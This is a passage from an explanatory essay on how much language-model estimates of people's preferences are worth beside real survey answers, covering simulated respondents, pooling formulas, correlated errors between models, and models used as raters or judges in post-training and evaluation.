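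GPT-4.1's figures are useless as percentages, but they are a fairly good guide to which genres are more popular. The 17 genres form 136 pairs, and a calculation from the published figures shows that GPT-4.1 ranks the more popular genre higher in 109 of them, or 80 per cent. It correctly puts classic rock at the top and opera near the bottom. Most of its mistakes involve folk, gospel or bluegrass, which it overrates even more than the other genres.

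This is one reason to ask a model to choose between options instead of rating them one at a time. A model that says yes too readily will say that donors would like both of the charity's drafts, but this bias doesn't affect its answer when the charity asks which draft donors would prefer. GPT-5.4 did well on the life stories, which were also choices between two options.

The accuracy of a simulated survey also depends on how much people have already said about the subject. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared a simulated survey with real polls. The simulation came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They ran the test for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result,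 but the pattern is what one would expect if models repeat poll results from their training data.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. The share of people who would vote for a candidate today is hard to determine, but anybody can check the number of ballots on election day. Forecasters can use whatever predicts that number, even if they never talk to voters. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that simulated data for 14 races typically missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. The simulation was a worse forecast than the polls, but not an absurd one. An assistant that estimates what people prefer is also forecasting, since it predicts what they would say or choose if somebody asked. It should be judged by its record,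 though few of the preferences it estimates can be checked against a count as clear as an election's.

GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and better ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2, have estimated the share of respondents giving each answer much more accurately on some questions.

### Which answers go together

A simulated survey can match the population's percentages on every question and still produce combinations of answers that no real person gives. If half the population answers yes to all 20 questions in a yes-or-no survey and the other half answers no to all of them, each question splits 50 to 50. A simulation that chooses each answer by coin toss will match all 20 percentages, but only about one in 500,000 of its respondents will give the same answer to every question, as all the real people do.

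This matters if the charity wants to write differently to different groups of donors, because it would need to know whether the donors who like a prayer at the start are also the ones who dislike photographs.

Models often get such links wrong when they simulate respondents. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one genre goes with liking another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The link between blues and classic rock was 0.40 among real people and 0.04 among simulated ones. The link between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 among real people and 0.61 in the simulation. Across all 136 pairs, the correlation between real and simulated links was only 0.06. The average strength was nearly the same (0.26 and 0.25), so a researcher who checked only the average would have missed the errors. These figures pool three models, and differences between the models may have created some of the false links.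 In Singapore, Lam and colleagues used a single newer model and found a correlation between real and simulated links of 0.28 for opinions on immigration and 0.57 for ethics.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compare people by all their answers together instead of comparing pairs of questions. They treat each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a point, and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. They then compare 100 real people who share certain characteristics, such as being women in their thirties, with 100 simulated people who have the same characteristics.

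For each real person, they find the nearest simulated one, and record the distance that 95 per cent of the real people fall within. They do the same for each real person's nearest real neighbour, and divide:

coverage gap = distance to the nearest simulated person / distance to the nearest other real person

A value of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be. A higher value means some real people have nobody like them in the simulation.

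Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models and some statistical methods that use the real answers on two American surveys. The simplest method draws the answer to each question independently, using the real percentages. A better one, a copula, also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers is correlated.

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
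|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with their percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six models did worse than a method that draws each answer separately, without regard to whether the answers fit together as one person's. The statistical methods had an advantage, because they start from the real percentages and the models do not. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' percentages for each question, the models did better than the separate draws but still worse than the copula. The models' failure therefore came partly from wrong percentages and partly from wrong combinations of answers.

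The models failed in two ways. Some produced people who were all close to a real respondent but left out the less typical respondents. Others, on the election survey, produced people whose combinations of answers were unlike any real respondent's. Simulating more people narrowed the gaps only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three of the models still had gaps between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, they would need at least 500,000 to reach 1.

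These were mostly small models, and each prompt included at most three of the person's earlier answers, which makes it hard to stay consistent over 100 questions. Including all the earlier answers reduced the gap in all twelve cases, and in two of them the gap was clearly smaller than for the separate draws. The larger models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did slightly better than the separate draws on the election survey. No model beat the copula in any setting.

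A model's simulated people may not reflect everything it has learned about these links. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* found that models could do better than lay people and academic experts at directly estimating how strongly the answers to two questions are correlated. As with percentages, the charity would probably learn more by asking the model about the link than by simulating donors and calculating it from their answers.

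### One person at a time

An assistant usually has to judge what one particular user wants, and even perfect knowledge of the majority's preference only partly helps with this. If 80 per cent of people prefer A and 20 per cent prefer B, a source that correctly identifies the majority's preference but attributes it to everyone will be wrong about 20 per cent of people.

| Question | The source's answer | How wrong it is |
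|---|---|---|
| Which option do most people prefer? | A | Correct |
| What share prefer A? | 100% | 20 points too high |
| How much do people vary (standard deviation)? | 0 points | 40 points too low |
| What does this person prefer? | A | Wrong for 1 person in 5 |
| What does this person prefer on ten such questions? | The majority's choice each time | Wrong at least once for 9 people in 10 |

The last row assumes that a person's answers to the ten questions are unrelated. The chance of giving the majority answer to all ten is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. A source that always gives the majority answer therefore matches few people's full set of answers.

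On any one question, the source is also wrong about everyone in the minority and no one else, and asking it again will not correct those errors. To do better, it needs information about each person.

Ku and colleagues tested how much such information helps. In their Taiwanese study, they gave three open models a voter's age, party and other background, the voter's answers to 28 questions, and the percentages for the whole population. The models then predicted the voter's answers to 14 other questions.

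| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% |
| Statistical model using background only | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5) | 52.1% |
| Statistical model trained on about 960 other voters | 58.3% |

A person's background alone predicted their answers almost no better than the most common answer did, and it added little when GPT-5.4 predicted choices between life stories. A person's other opinions were more useful. Qwen3.5 beat the most common answer by less than half of the trained model's 11.7-point margin, though Ku and colleagues emphasise that it came within about 6 points of the trained model without having seen any other voter's answers.

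The language models' accuracy varied with the subject. They correctly predicted 67 per cent of voters' answers about which party was best at improving welfare, slightly more than the trained model did, because the party a voter supports largely determines such views. The question of whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification had 11 options, and the language models predicted 23 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the trained model.

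The two best language models also kept about 85 per cent of the real standard deviation, compared with 24 per cent in the Singapore study. The studies differ in many ways, but the Taiwanese prompts included each voter's real opinions, which probably supplied much of the variety that a model does not produce from a description alone.

Park and colleagues gave models much more information, interviewing each person for two hours and then having a model answer survey questions as that person. According to Ku and colleagues, the model matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the model would match 68 per cent.

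A model can raise this figure just by knowing what the majority thinks, so the figure does not show how much the model learned about individuals. If people split 80 to 20 on a question and repeat their own answers 85 per cent of the time, somebody who always names the majority's choice would score 94 per cent (80 / 85) without knowing anything about the individuals. Park and colleagues themselves warned, as Kumagae and Kaneko point out, that a model can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes go together.

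A correlation across people is a stricter test, because a source that gives everyone the same answer can't score well on it. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used this test on *digital twins*, simulations of particular people based on a detailed record of their earlier answers. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was 0.20, which accounts for 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal record. Some of the shortfall comes from people's own inconsistency. When the same people chose between life stories twice, their two choices had a correlation of only 0.49, though that is still well above 0.20.

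Adding interview transcripts has not yet made simulated surveys a substitute for surveying people. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes an attempt to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans using increasing amounts of information about them, from none to their background plus full interview transcripts. The researchers, who work for a company that recruits survey participants, recommend simulation for exploring which way opinion leans, but not for measuring it.

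A model's own leaning is even less informative about individuals than these simulations, because it is the same whoever asks. If a user wants to know whether her sister would prefer the happy life or the meaningful one, the leaning is at best evidence of what most people would choose. Knowing that the sister is 40, married and a teacher would add little. If the user adds that her sister gave up a comfortable job last year to open a school, the model should rely on that instead.

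## How much a model's answer should count beside real answers

Suppose the charity asks 25 randomly chosen donors about its two letters, and 15 of them, or 60 per cent, prefer draft A. A model estimates that 40 per cent of all donors would prefer it. Neither figure is certain, so the charity has to decide how much weight to give each. That depends on how accurate each source usually is, which is easier to compare if the accuracy of both is measured in the same unit.

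### Worth in respondents

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues define a model's *worth in respondents* as the number of randomly chosen people whose pooled answers would be as accurate, on average, as the model's estimates. They calculate it in three steps.

1. For each question, they multiply the share of people who chose each option by the share who did not, and add up the results. If 60 per cent prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, this gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. The expected squared error of a random sample of *n* people is this number divided by *n*.
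2. They subtract the real share for each option from the model's estimate, square the differences and add them up. If the model estimates 50 per cent for each option, this gives 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.
3. They average both numbers over many questions, call the averages V and G, and divide:

   r = V / G

If every question were like this one, the model's answer would count as much as answers from 0.48 / 0.02, or 24, respondents. Averaging across questions matters because a model can get a single figure right by luck.

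To combine the model's estimate with real answers, the charity can treat the model as *r* extra people:

pooled share = (n × people's share + r × model's share) / (n + r)

With 25 donors at 60 per cent and a model's answer of 40 per cent that counts as much as 23 donors, the weighted average is (25 × 60 + 23 × 40) / 48, or about 50 per cent.

If the donors get a fraction *w* of the weight and the model gets the rest, the expected squared error is w² × V / n + (1 − w)² × V / r. This is smallest when *w* is n / (n + r), and it then equals V / (n + r), the same as for n + r people. In the example, adding the model's answer lowers the typical error from about 10 points to 7. The model matters less as more donors answer. If 400 donors had answered and 60 per cent had favoured A, the same model would lower the estimate only to 59 per cent.

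By the same measure, Ruth and Sam's uniform prior counted as two respondents. A model that counts as 23 has far more initial weight, although it is not a member of the population.

The charity can't know *r* exactly for its own letters, but the rule still works if its estimate is somewhat wrong. On average, any weight up to twice the model's true worth gives a better estimate than the people alone, and a weight of three times the true worth raises the squared error by at most 12.5 per cent. Bang and colleagues tested this by estimating each model's worth on some surveys and applying that estimate to another. The estimates ranged from 7 to 203 per cent of the true figure. Pooling still gave better results than the real respondents alone for all 128 combinations of model and survey, whether there were 5, 20 or 100 respondents.

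### What current models are worth

The study covers sixteen models from six developers. It uses 961 older questions from seven survey programmes, whose results were public before the developers trained the models, and 250 questions from 25 recent poll releases in nine countries. Pollsters began asking the recent questions in October and early November 2026, after all the models had been trained. Each model read a description of the population and estimated what percentage had chosen each option, without searching the web. The three smallest models could not state percentages reliably, so the researchers had each one answer as a member of the population and used the probability it gave to each option.

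| Source of the estimate | Worth on 961 older questions | Worth on 250 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| The same share for every option | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 20.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6-astra | 20.7 | 34.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 49.1 |
| All sixteen models together | 24.8 | 50 |

Even an estimate made with no knowledge is worth something (first row), because real opinion is seldom unanimous. Another population's real answer to the same question, such as a neighbouring country's, is worth 9.8 respondents on the older questions, more than an answer from any of the five open models.

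The models did better on the new questions even though they could not have read the results. Most of the new questions came from the United States and western Europe, where every model is more accurate. On the older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 respondents for American questions from the Pew Research Center and 45 for the European Social Survey, but only 17 for surveys in Africa and Latin America. One would expect this gap, since Americans and Europeans write more of the training text.

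Claude Fable 5.2's worth was 345 on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey. The next best model reached 91, but Claude Fable 5.2 had probably memorised many of the results.

An average also hides large differences between questions. For half of the older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was at least as accurate as about 59 respondents would be. Overall, it is worth only 23 respondents because a few of its estimates were very wrong. The worst tenth of questions account for 51 per cent of its total squared error, and the charity can't tell from an estimate whether its question is in that tenth. If choosing the wrong letter would be expensive, the charity should ask more donors than the average suggests.

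The charity wants to know which text people like, and opinion polls may be a poor guide to that. Bang and colleagues also had twelve models estimate how people would choose between four AI-written replies, using 130 of the requests that Zhang and colleagues had collected. Each model was worth between 5 and 14 people, fewer than the best models were worth on opinion questions. For the letters, a weight of about 10 would therefore be more cautious than 23, and would move the charity's 60 per cent to 54.

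### Whether larger models will be worth more

Larger models generally scored higher in this study. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) looked at whether this is likely to continue. They first tested 85 small models trained on the same text with different amounts of computing power. Models trained with more computing power were steadily better at predicting how groups of people had answered the World Values Survey.

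They then compared 35 base models with up to 70 billion parameters. Models that did better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning also predicted Canadians' opinions better. General ability explained 60 per cent of the differences between models for Canada, but only 6 per cent for Pakistan. The link tended to be weaker for countries whose large cities the training text seldom mentions.

Worth follows a similar pattern, rising from 8 respondents for the weakest model to 79 for the strongest on the American Pew questions, but only from 5 to 17 on the African ones. Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times more computing power could remove most of the error for Myanmar, one of the countries that models predict worst. That estimate extends a trend far beyond the models they tested, and they advise caution about it. On some tasks, including choices about risk, scaling up did not bring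 models closer to people.

Models can also be trained on human answers. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained one called Chiron, which predicted individuals' behaviour up to 28.4 per cent better than leading general models. The figures above might therefore underestimate how much a specialised model's answers are worth.

### Worth depends on the task

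The number of people a model can replace depends on what you need the people for. Gao, Han and Liang (2026) used a different measure in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* They gave GPT-4, an old model, descriptions of individual Americans and had it predict facts about them, such as whether they owned a home. They then trained standard statistical methods on data from more and more real people until the methods predicted as well as GPT-4.

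The statistical methods needed at least 590 people to match GPT-4 on home ownership, 41 on drinking and 17 on hourly wages. For smoking, the study found no evidence that GPT-4 was worth more than a single person. Yet GPT-4 was wrong about as often on smoking (23 per cent of people) as on home ownership (24 per cent). Smoking is probably easier to predict without much data because most people don't smoke. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that a model adds much information.

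These figures can't replace *r* in the pooling rule because they describe predictions about individuals, not the share of a population. But they do show that a model's usefulness on one subject is a poor guide to its usefulness on another, even when the people are the same.

### Why asking more models adds so little

On the older questions, the sixteen models together were worth 24.8 respondents, compared with 23.2 for the best one alone. If their errors were unrelated, their combined worth would have been 207. Even the small gain from combining them is overstated, because Bang and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on those same questions. When they later repeated the test with eleven models on two new poll reports, the best model was worth 33 respondents and all eleven together were worth 34.

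The models gain little from one another because much of their error is shared. Suppose two models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates multiplies the worth of one model by

2 / (1 + ρ)

Adding a second model's answer doubles the worth of the evidence if the two models' errors are unrelated, but raises it by only 11 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Pairs of GPT and Claude models of similar strength had error correlations between 0.68 and 0.81, although different companies had trained them.

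Weaker models help even less, because they tend to make the same errors as a stronger model and add their own. The best combination therefore gives them very little weight. Across all 120 pairs, adding the weaker model raised the worth of the stronger one by a median of 2.7 per cent. Asking one model twice and averaging the answers raised its worth by 1 to 3 per cent.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. The two strongest models' estimates were much closer to each other than to the real results. When the best model's estimate of a share was off by more than five points, the second-best model's estimate was off in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

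The same thing happens when models judge questions that have a right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones, and that the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts amounted to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families, so adding a model from the same family provides less independent evidence than adding one from another family.

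Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. Zerhoudi tested whether six models disagreed more on estimates that were wrong by over ten points. If you pick one such estimate and one better estimate at random, the models disagree more about the worse one 71 per cent of the time. For estimates of the difference between two countries, the figure is 87 per cent. Disagreement does not reveal errors that the models share, but many of these errors are the same for both countries and cancel out in the difference.

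Even for differences, disagreement between models fails to flag many errors. When Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement, 55 per cent of the rest were still wrong by over ten points, down from 64 per cent. These figures leave out cases in which the samples were too small to tell. If the charity's models disagree about a letter, the charity has a good reason to ask donors, but it shouldn't skip asking them just because the models agree.

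### How many simulated answers to collect

A researcher who uses silicon sampling can easily collect 10,000 answers from one model. The usual formula would give a tiny margin of error, but it would only measure uncertainty about what the model says. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40 per cent of people would say yes, but 60 per cent of the model's simulated people do. The margin is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and with 18 or more it is so narrow that the range it gives no longer includes the true figure.

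Their method finds a number in between by using questions that real people have already answered.

1. Collect many simulated answers to each of these questions.
2. Work out a range for the real result from the first answer, then from the first two, the first three, and so on.
3. For each number of answers, count how often the real result falls outside the range.
4. Choose the largest number for which this, and every smaller number, keeps the misses below a set limit.

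The researcher then uses that many simulated answers for a new question of the same kind. Huang and colleagues explain why more would not help by comparing the model to a call centre with a small staff, where each call reaches one of them at random. After enough calls, you know exactly what the staff think, but you learn nothing about everyone else by calling again.

The chosen number, adjusted for the extra width the method adds to each range, estimates how many people the model can stand in for. Among eight mostly older models, GPT-4o had the highest estimate for American opinion questions, at about 58 people. When the models imitated pupils answering school maths questions, none had an estimate much above 20.

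GPT-4o's 58 and Claude Fable 5.2's 23 can't be compared directly, because Huang and colleagues measured whether a range included the average answer, while Bang and colleagues measured squared error over all the options. When Bang and colleagues applied a version of the range-based measure to their own sixteen models, it typically gave about half, the same as or twice their original figure, depending on how strict they made it. The two measures ranked the models in much the same order, so they are better for comparing models than for deciding exactly how many people a model can replace.

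### Why real answers help more

A second model that shares the first one's errors is almost useless as a check, but a real answer to a related question is very useful because it shows how far off the model's estimates may be. Suppose a model estimates that 70 per cent of a charity's donors would like a letter about flood victims and 60 per cent would like one about a school. An earlier survey found that only 45 per cent liked the school letter, so the model's estimate was 15 points too high. Its estimate for the flood letter is probably too high by a similar amount, so the charity can lower it from 70 to 55 per cent.

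If the two errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, this correction multiplies the model's worth by

1 / (2 × (1 − ρ))

At a correlation of 0.8, the correction makes the model's answer worth 2.5 times as much, whereas a second model with the same correlation would have added 11 per cent to its worth. Below 0.5, the correction adds more error than it removes, so the charity should use an earlier letter that resembles the new one.

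Bang and colleagues compared the two kinds of help on 246 questions from a weekly American poll. Claude Fable 5.2 by itself was worth 31.2 respondents.

| What they added to Claude Fable 5.2 | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2 |
| Twelve other models | 32.7 |
| Real results of 3 other questions | 38.5 |
| Real results of 10 other questions | 45.3 |
| Real results of half the survey | 50.5 |

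One study put real survey results into the prompt and let the model decide how to use them. Results from the same survey helped, but recent results from other pollsters hardly did, so the gain did not come simply from giving the model newer information. The gain was largest when the prompt included results for a question from the same set as the one being predicted, such as the popularity of another politician.

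Knowing a poll's overall result helps even more when estimating the answers of groups within it. For groups such as women, young people or Republicans, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth answers from 27 members of the group on average. Assuming that each group answered like the whole population was worth 15. When the prompt included the real overall result, the model's estimates were worth 163. Most of the improvement came from adding the model's predicted difference between the group and the population to the real result. That adjustment alone produced estimates worth 116.

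The model can therefore estimate the difference between two groups much better than it estimates what either group thinks. If the charity knows that 60 per cent of all its donors prefer A, a model may help it guess the figure for donors over 70. But only errors that affect both groups equally cancel out. In Zerhoudi's study, estimates of the difference between two countries were still wrong by 17 points on average, compared with 20 for a single country.

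A recent poll result on the same question is better evidence than any model's estimate. When the weekly poll repeated a question within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as answers from 286 respondents, and pooling it with any model's own estimate improved it by at most 1 per cent. An assistant that can look up a recent poll should do so and give its own estimate almost no weight.

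Results are similar for whole sets of answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested how well 37 models reproduced a survey, and the best scored 0.81. A copula, the statistical method that also did well in Kumagae and Kaneko's test, scored 0.82 using only other respondents' answers.

If the charity has several questions and can afford only a few interviews, it should ask a few people about every question. Bang and colleagues compared two ways to spend an average of 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's estimates was worth 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half of the questions, and using their answers to help the model estimate the other half, was worth 72.

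### What a bare leaning is worth

The models in these studies estimated what other people would answer or imitated them. None of the studies measured a model's own leaning, but its worth as evidence can still be calculated under a simple assumption.

Suppose that on every question 71 per cent of people choose the majority's option, about the same share as for the life stories. Suppose also that a model's leaning matches the majority 86 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the earlier estimate for a single answer from GPT-5.4. V is then 2 × 0.71 × 0.29, or 0.412.

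A leaning names one option, so someone has to turn it into a percentage. If they assume that everybody shares the leaning, they miss by 29 points when the model is right about the majority and by 71 points when it is wrong:

G = 0.86 × 2 × 0.29² + 0.14 × 2 × 0.71² = 0.286

The leaning is then worth 0.412 / 0.286, or about 1.4 respondents. If they instead assume that 71 per cent of people share it, they are exactly right when the model is right and miss by 42 points when it is wrong:

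G = 0.14 × 2 × 0.42² = 0.049

The same leaning now counts as much as about 8 respondents. A slightly lower percentage is better still, because the model may be wrong about the majority. The best percentage is 0.86 × 71 + 0.14 × 29, or 65 per cent.

| Share of people assumed to agree with the model | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 |
| 71% | 8.3 |
| 65% | 9.7 |
| 50% (ignoring the leaning) | 4.7 |

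A model that treats its own preference as everyone's would therefore do worse than one that ignored its preference and guessed 50 per cent. If the model uses its preference more cautiously, that preference is worth about twice as much as the 50 per cent guess.

The three smallest models in Bang and colleagues' study were too sure of their answers. When they answered as a member of the population, the raw probabilities they gave to the options were worth 1.3, 1.8 and 3.9 respondents, less than the assumption that every option was equally popular would have been worth. After the researchers made the probabilities less extreme and corrected for answers such as "don't know", the models' answers were worth between 6.2 and 7.1 respondents.

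The calculation somewhat overstates the leaning's value because it assumes every question divides people equally. If the majority's share varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best figure falls from 9.7 to about 6.3 respondents, and the figure for guessing 50 per cent falls from 4.7 to 3.6. The leaning could be worth much less on subjects where training has fixed the model's answer.

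A model's leaning that counts as 10 respondents can change a close decision, but it matters less as more people answer. Suppose 9 of 20 donors (45 per cent) prefer draft A to draft B, and the model also prefers A. The charity treats the model's leaning as 65 per cent support for A and counts it as 10 people. The pooled share for A is (20 × 45 + 10 × 65) / 30, or 52 per cent, so A moves ahead. If 45 of 100 donors had preferred A, the pooled share would be 47 per cent and B would stay ahead.

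### The leaning beside the model's own estimate

The charity can usually get a direct estimate from the same model too. It then can't just add the leaning's 10 respondents to the total, because how much the leaning adds depends on whether it and the estimate are wrong on the same questions. The figures below apply the general pooling rule to an estimate worth 23 respondents and a leaning worth 10.

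| Correlation between the errors of the leaning and the estimate | Worth of both together | Added by the leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 1 |
| 0.66 | 23 | 0 |

Above 0.66, the leaning would deserve a negative weight, as in the test of the fourth premise where *c* is below zero.

Nobody appears to have measured how closely the errors in a model's real leaning correlate with the errors in its direct estimate. The closest figure comes from Qwen3.5-9B, which both estimated percentages and answered as a member of the population. The errors of the two methods had a correlation of 0.84. Because the methods were about equally accurate, the formula for two models implies that combining them would give about 9 per cent more information than using one alone. This is one small model playing a role, but it suggests that a model's different answers to a question rely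 on much the same information. Until someone measures the correlation, an assistant that has already made a careful direct estimate should give its own leaning no more weight than a few respondents.

Asking again does not get around this. If *k* equally accurate answers all have errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

times as much as one. When Bang and colleagues ran the same models twice, the errors of the two runs had correlations between 0.92 and 0.96. At 0.94, a hundred runs are worth only 6 per cent more than one, so they would raise a model's worth from 23 to about 24.5 respondents. Asking the model's close relatives adds almost as little.

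## Model judgments used in place of human ones

Pooling a model's answer with people's answers works only if somebody has asked people. In two common practices nobody has, and the model's judgment takes the place of a person's. Developers use models to rate other models' replies, and assistants make choices for users who are not there to say what they want.

### Models as raters

The human ratings used in post-training are slow and expensive to collect. In 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a two-stage method that replaced some of them with ratings from a model.

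1. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer by a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The trained model wrote pairs of answers, and a model picked the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers used these picks to train another model to score answers, and reinforcement learning then rewarded answers with high scores.

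People still rated helpfulness, while the model rated harmlessness. When the model reasoned before picking, it was so confident that the researchers limited its stated probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, so that no single pick had much influence.

Researchers now also use models as *judges* to grade answers on tests that have no answer key. A judge's verdict depends partly on its instructions and partly on the model's own leanings. An instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer" leaves most of the decision to the model.

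### How often judges agree with people

Three recent tests compared how well a model agreed with people to how well people agreed with one another. In *GDPval* (2025), experts chose the better of two pieces of professional work. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether a chatbot's reply broke a particular rule. In *MKA* (2026), raters applied pass-or-fail criteria to professional tasks.

| Test | Model and person agree | Two people agree |
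|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 66% | 71% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *MKA* | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The model comes close to the human figure each time, but a small gap can still mean a large difference in reliability. In *MKA*, two people disagreed on 0.2 per cent of verdicts, while the model and a person disagreed on 3.8 per cent, 19 times as many.

A model could also agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every comparison, that split would be 82 to 18, and a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with an expert 82 per cent of the time. On the same assumption, the actual judge picked the majority's favourite in about 75 per cent of comparisons, compared with 82 per cent for a single expert.

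An unfair comparison can make a model judge look better than human raters. Researchers often compare the model with the median of all the human ratings, but compare people with one another. The median is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this using ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe changes to their code. Six volunteers had rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.75 against the volunteers' median, while the volunteers scored 0.69 against one another. Comparing each volunteer with the median of the other five raised the human score to 0.78. Newer models scored lower than GPT-4 on this task, with 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.1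 Pro.

Model judges can also seem to beat people on the items that people dispute most. On summaries of computer code that three raters had all scored differently, GPT-4-turbo led the human raters by 0.43 in judging the content. He et al. then treated one of the human raters as the judge, using summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person had a similar lead, of 0.48 for Java programs and 0.39 for Python. Selecting items because certain raters disagree about them makes those raters look unreliable, so almost any outsider will look good by comparison.

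### A test for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether a model may replace human raters. The test requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 rated items.

1. Set one rater aside. Call her Maria.
2. For each item, check whether the model's rating or Maria's is closer to the other raters' ratings. A tie counts for both.
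3. Work out the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Maria, and the share on which she does at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract an allowance from Maria's share, because human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts.
5. If the model's share is still larger, by more than chance would explain, the model beats Maria.
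6. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Maria and the model rate 100 pairs of charity letters. The model is closer to the other raters on 15 pairs, Maria is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model scores 80 per cent and Maria scores 85. The allowance is then subtracted from Maria's score. With an allowance of 20 points, the model clearly beats her adjusted score (80 against 65). With an allowance of 10, the difference (80 against 75) could easily be due to chance. Maria did slightly better before the allowance was subtracted, so a model that passes may be good enough for its price without being as good as a person.

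Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models from 2024. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was a dataset in which experts compared two conversations with chatbots, the task most like the ratings used in post-training.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the test that also works when different people have rated different items. It draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's rating, and checks whether disagreement among the three rises by more than 10 per cent. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets.

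These tests are least informative about matters of taste, where a developer might most want to use them. Omar and colleagues found that agreement between people was below 0.2 in most of the datasets in which people chose between outputs from AI models. When people hardly agree, replacing one of them with a model changes little, and in simulations even random ratings began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

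A model can also pass overall while misjudging a particular group. On ratings of chatbot safety, four models passed when the test pooled all the raters, but three of them failed with Latino raters. Neither version of the test can detect errors that the model shares with the human raters.

A model that passes could replace one rater on a panel. Replacing the whole panel with copies of that model is much riskier, because the copies would all make nearly the same errors.

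### When the model is the better rater

Human ratings have faults too. They can be slow, and each comparison in *GDPval* took an expert more than an hour on average. People are also inconsistent, as they were when choosing between life stories.

Adding the model's rating increased agreement on the panel in 49 of the 71 combinations that passed with the standard prompt. Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the model was more accurate, but Omar and colleagues could check accuracy on one set of pictures with known labels. On that set, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

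The case for using a model is strongest when most people agree but individuals often make mistakes. All eleven models that rated restaurant reviews passed, and people's agreement on those reviews was 0.72. When people agree almost perfectly, as in *MKA*, one person's judgment is already a very good guide, so a model can add little. But if people really want different things, higher agreement isn't an improvement, because the model may have raised it by leaving out the minority's view.

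### A taste for AI-written text

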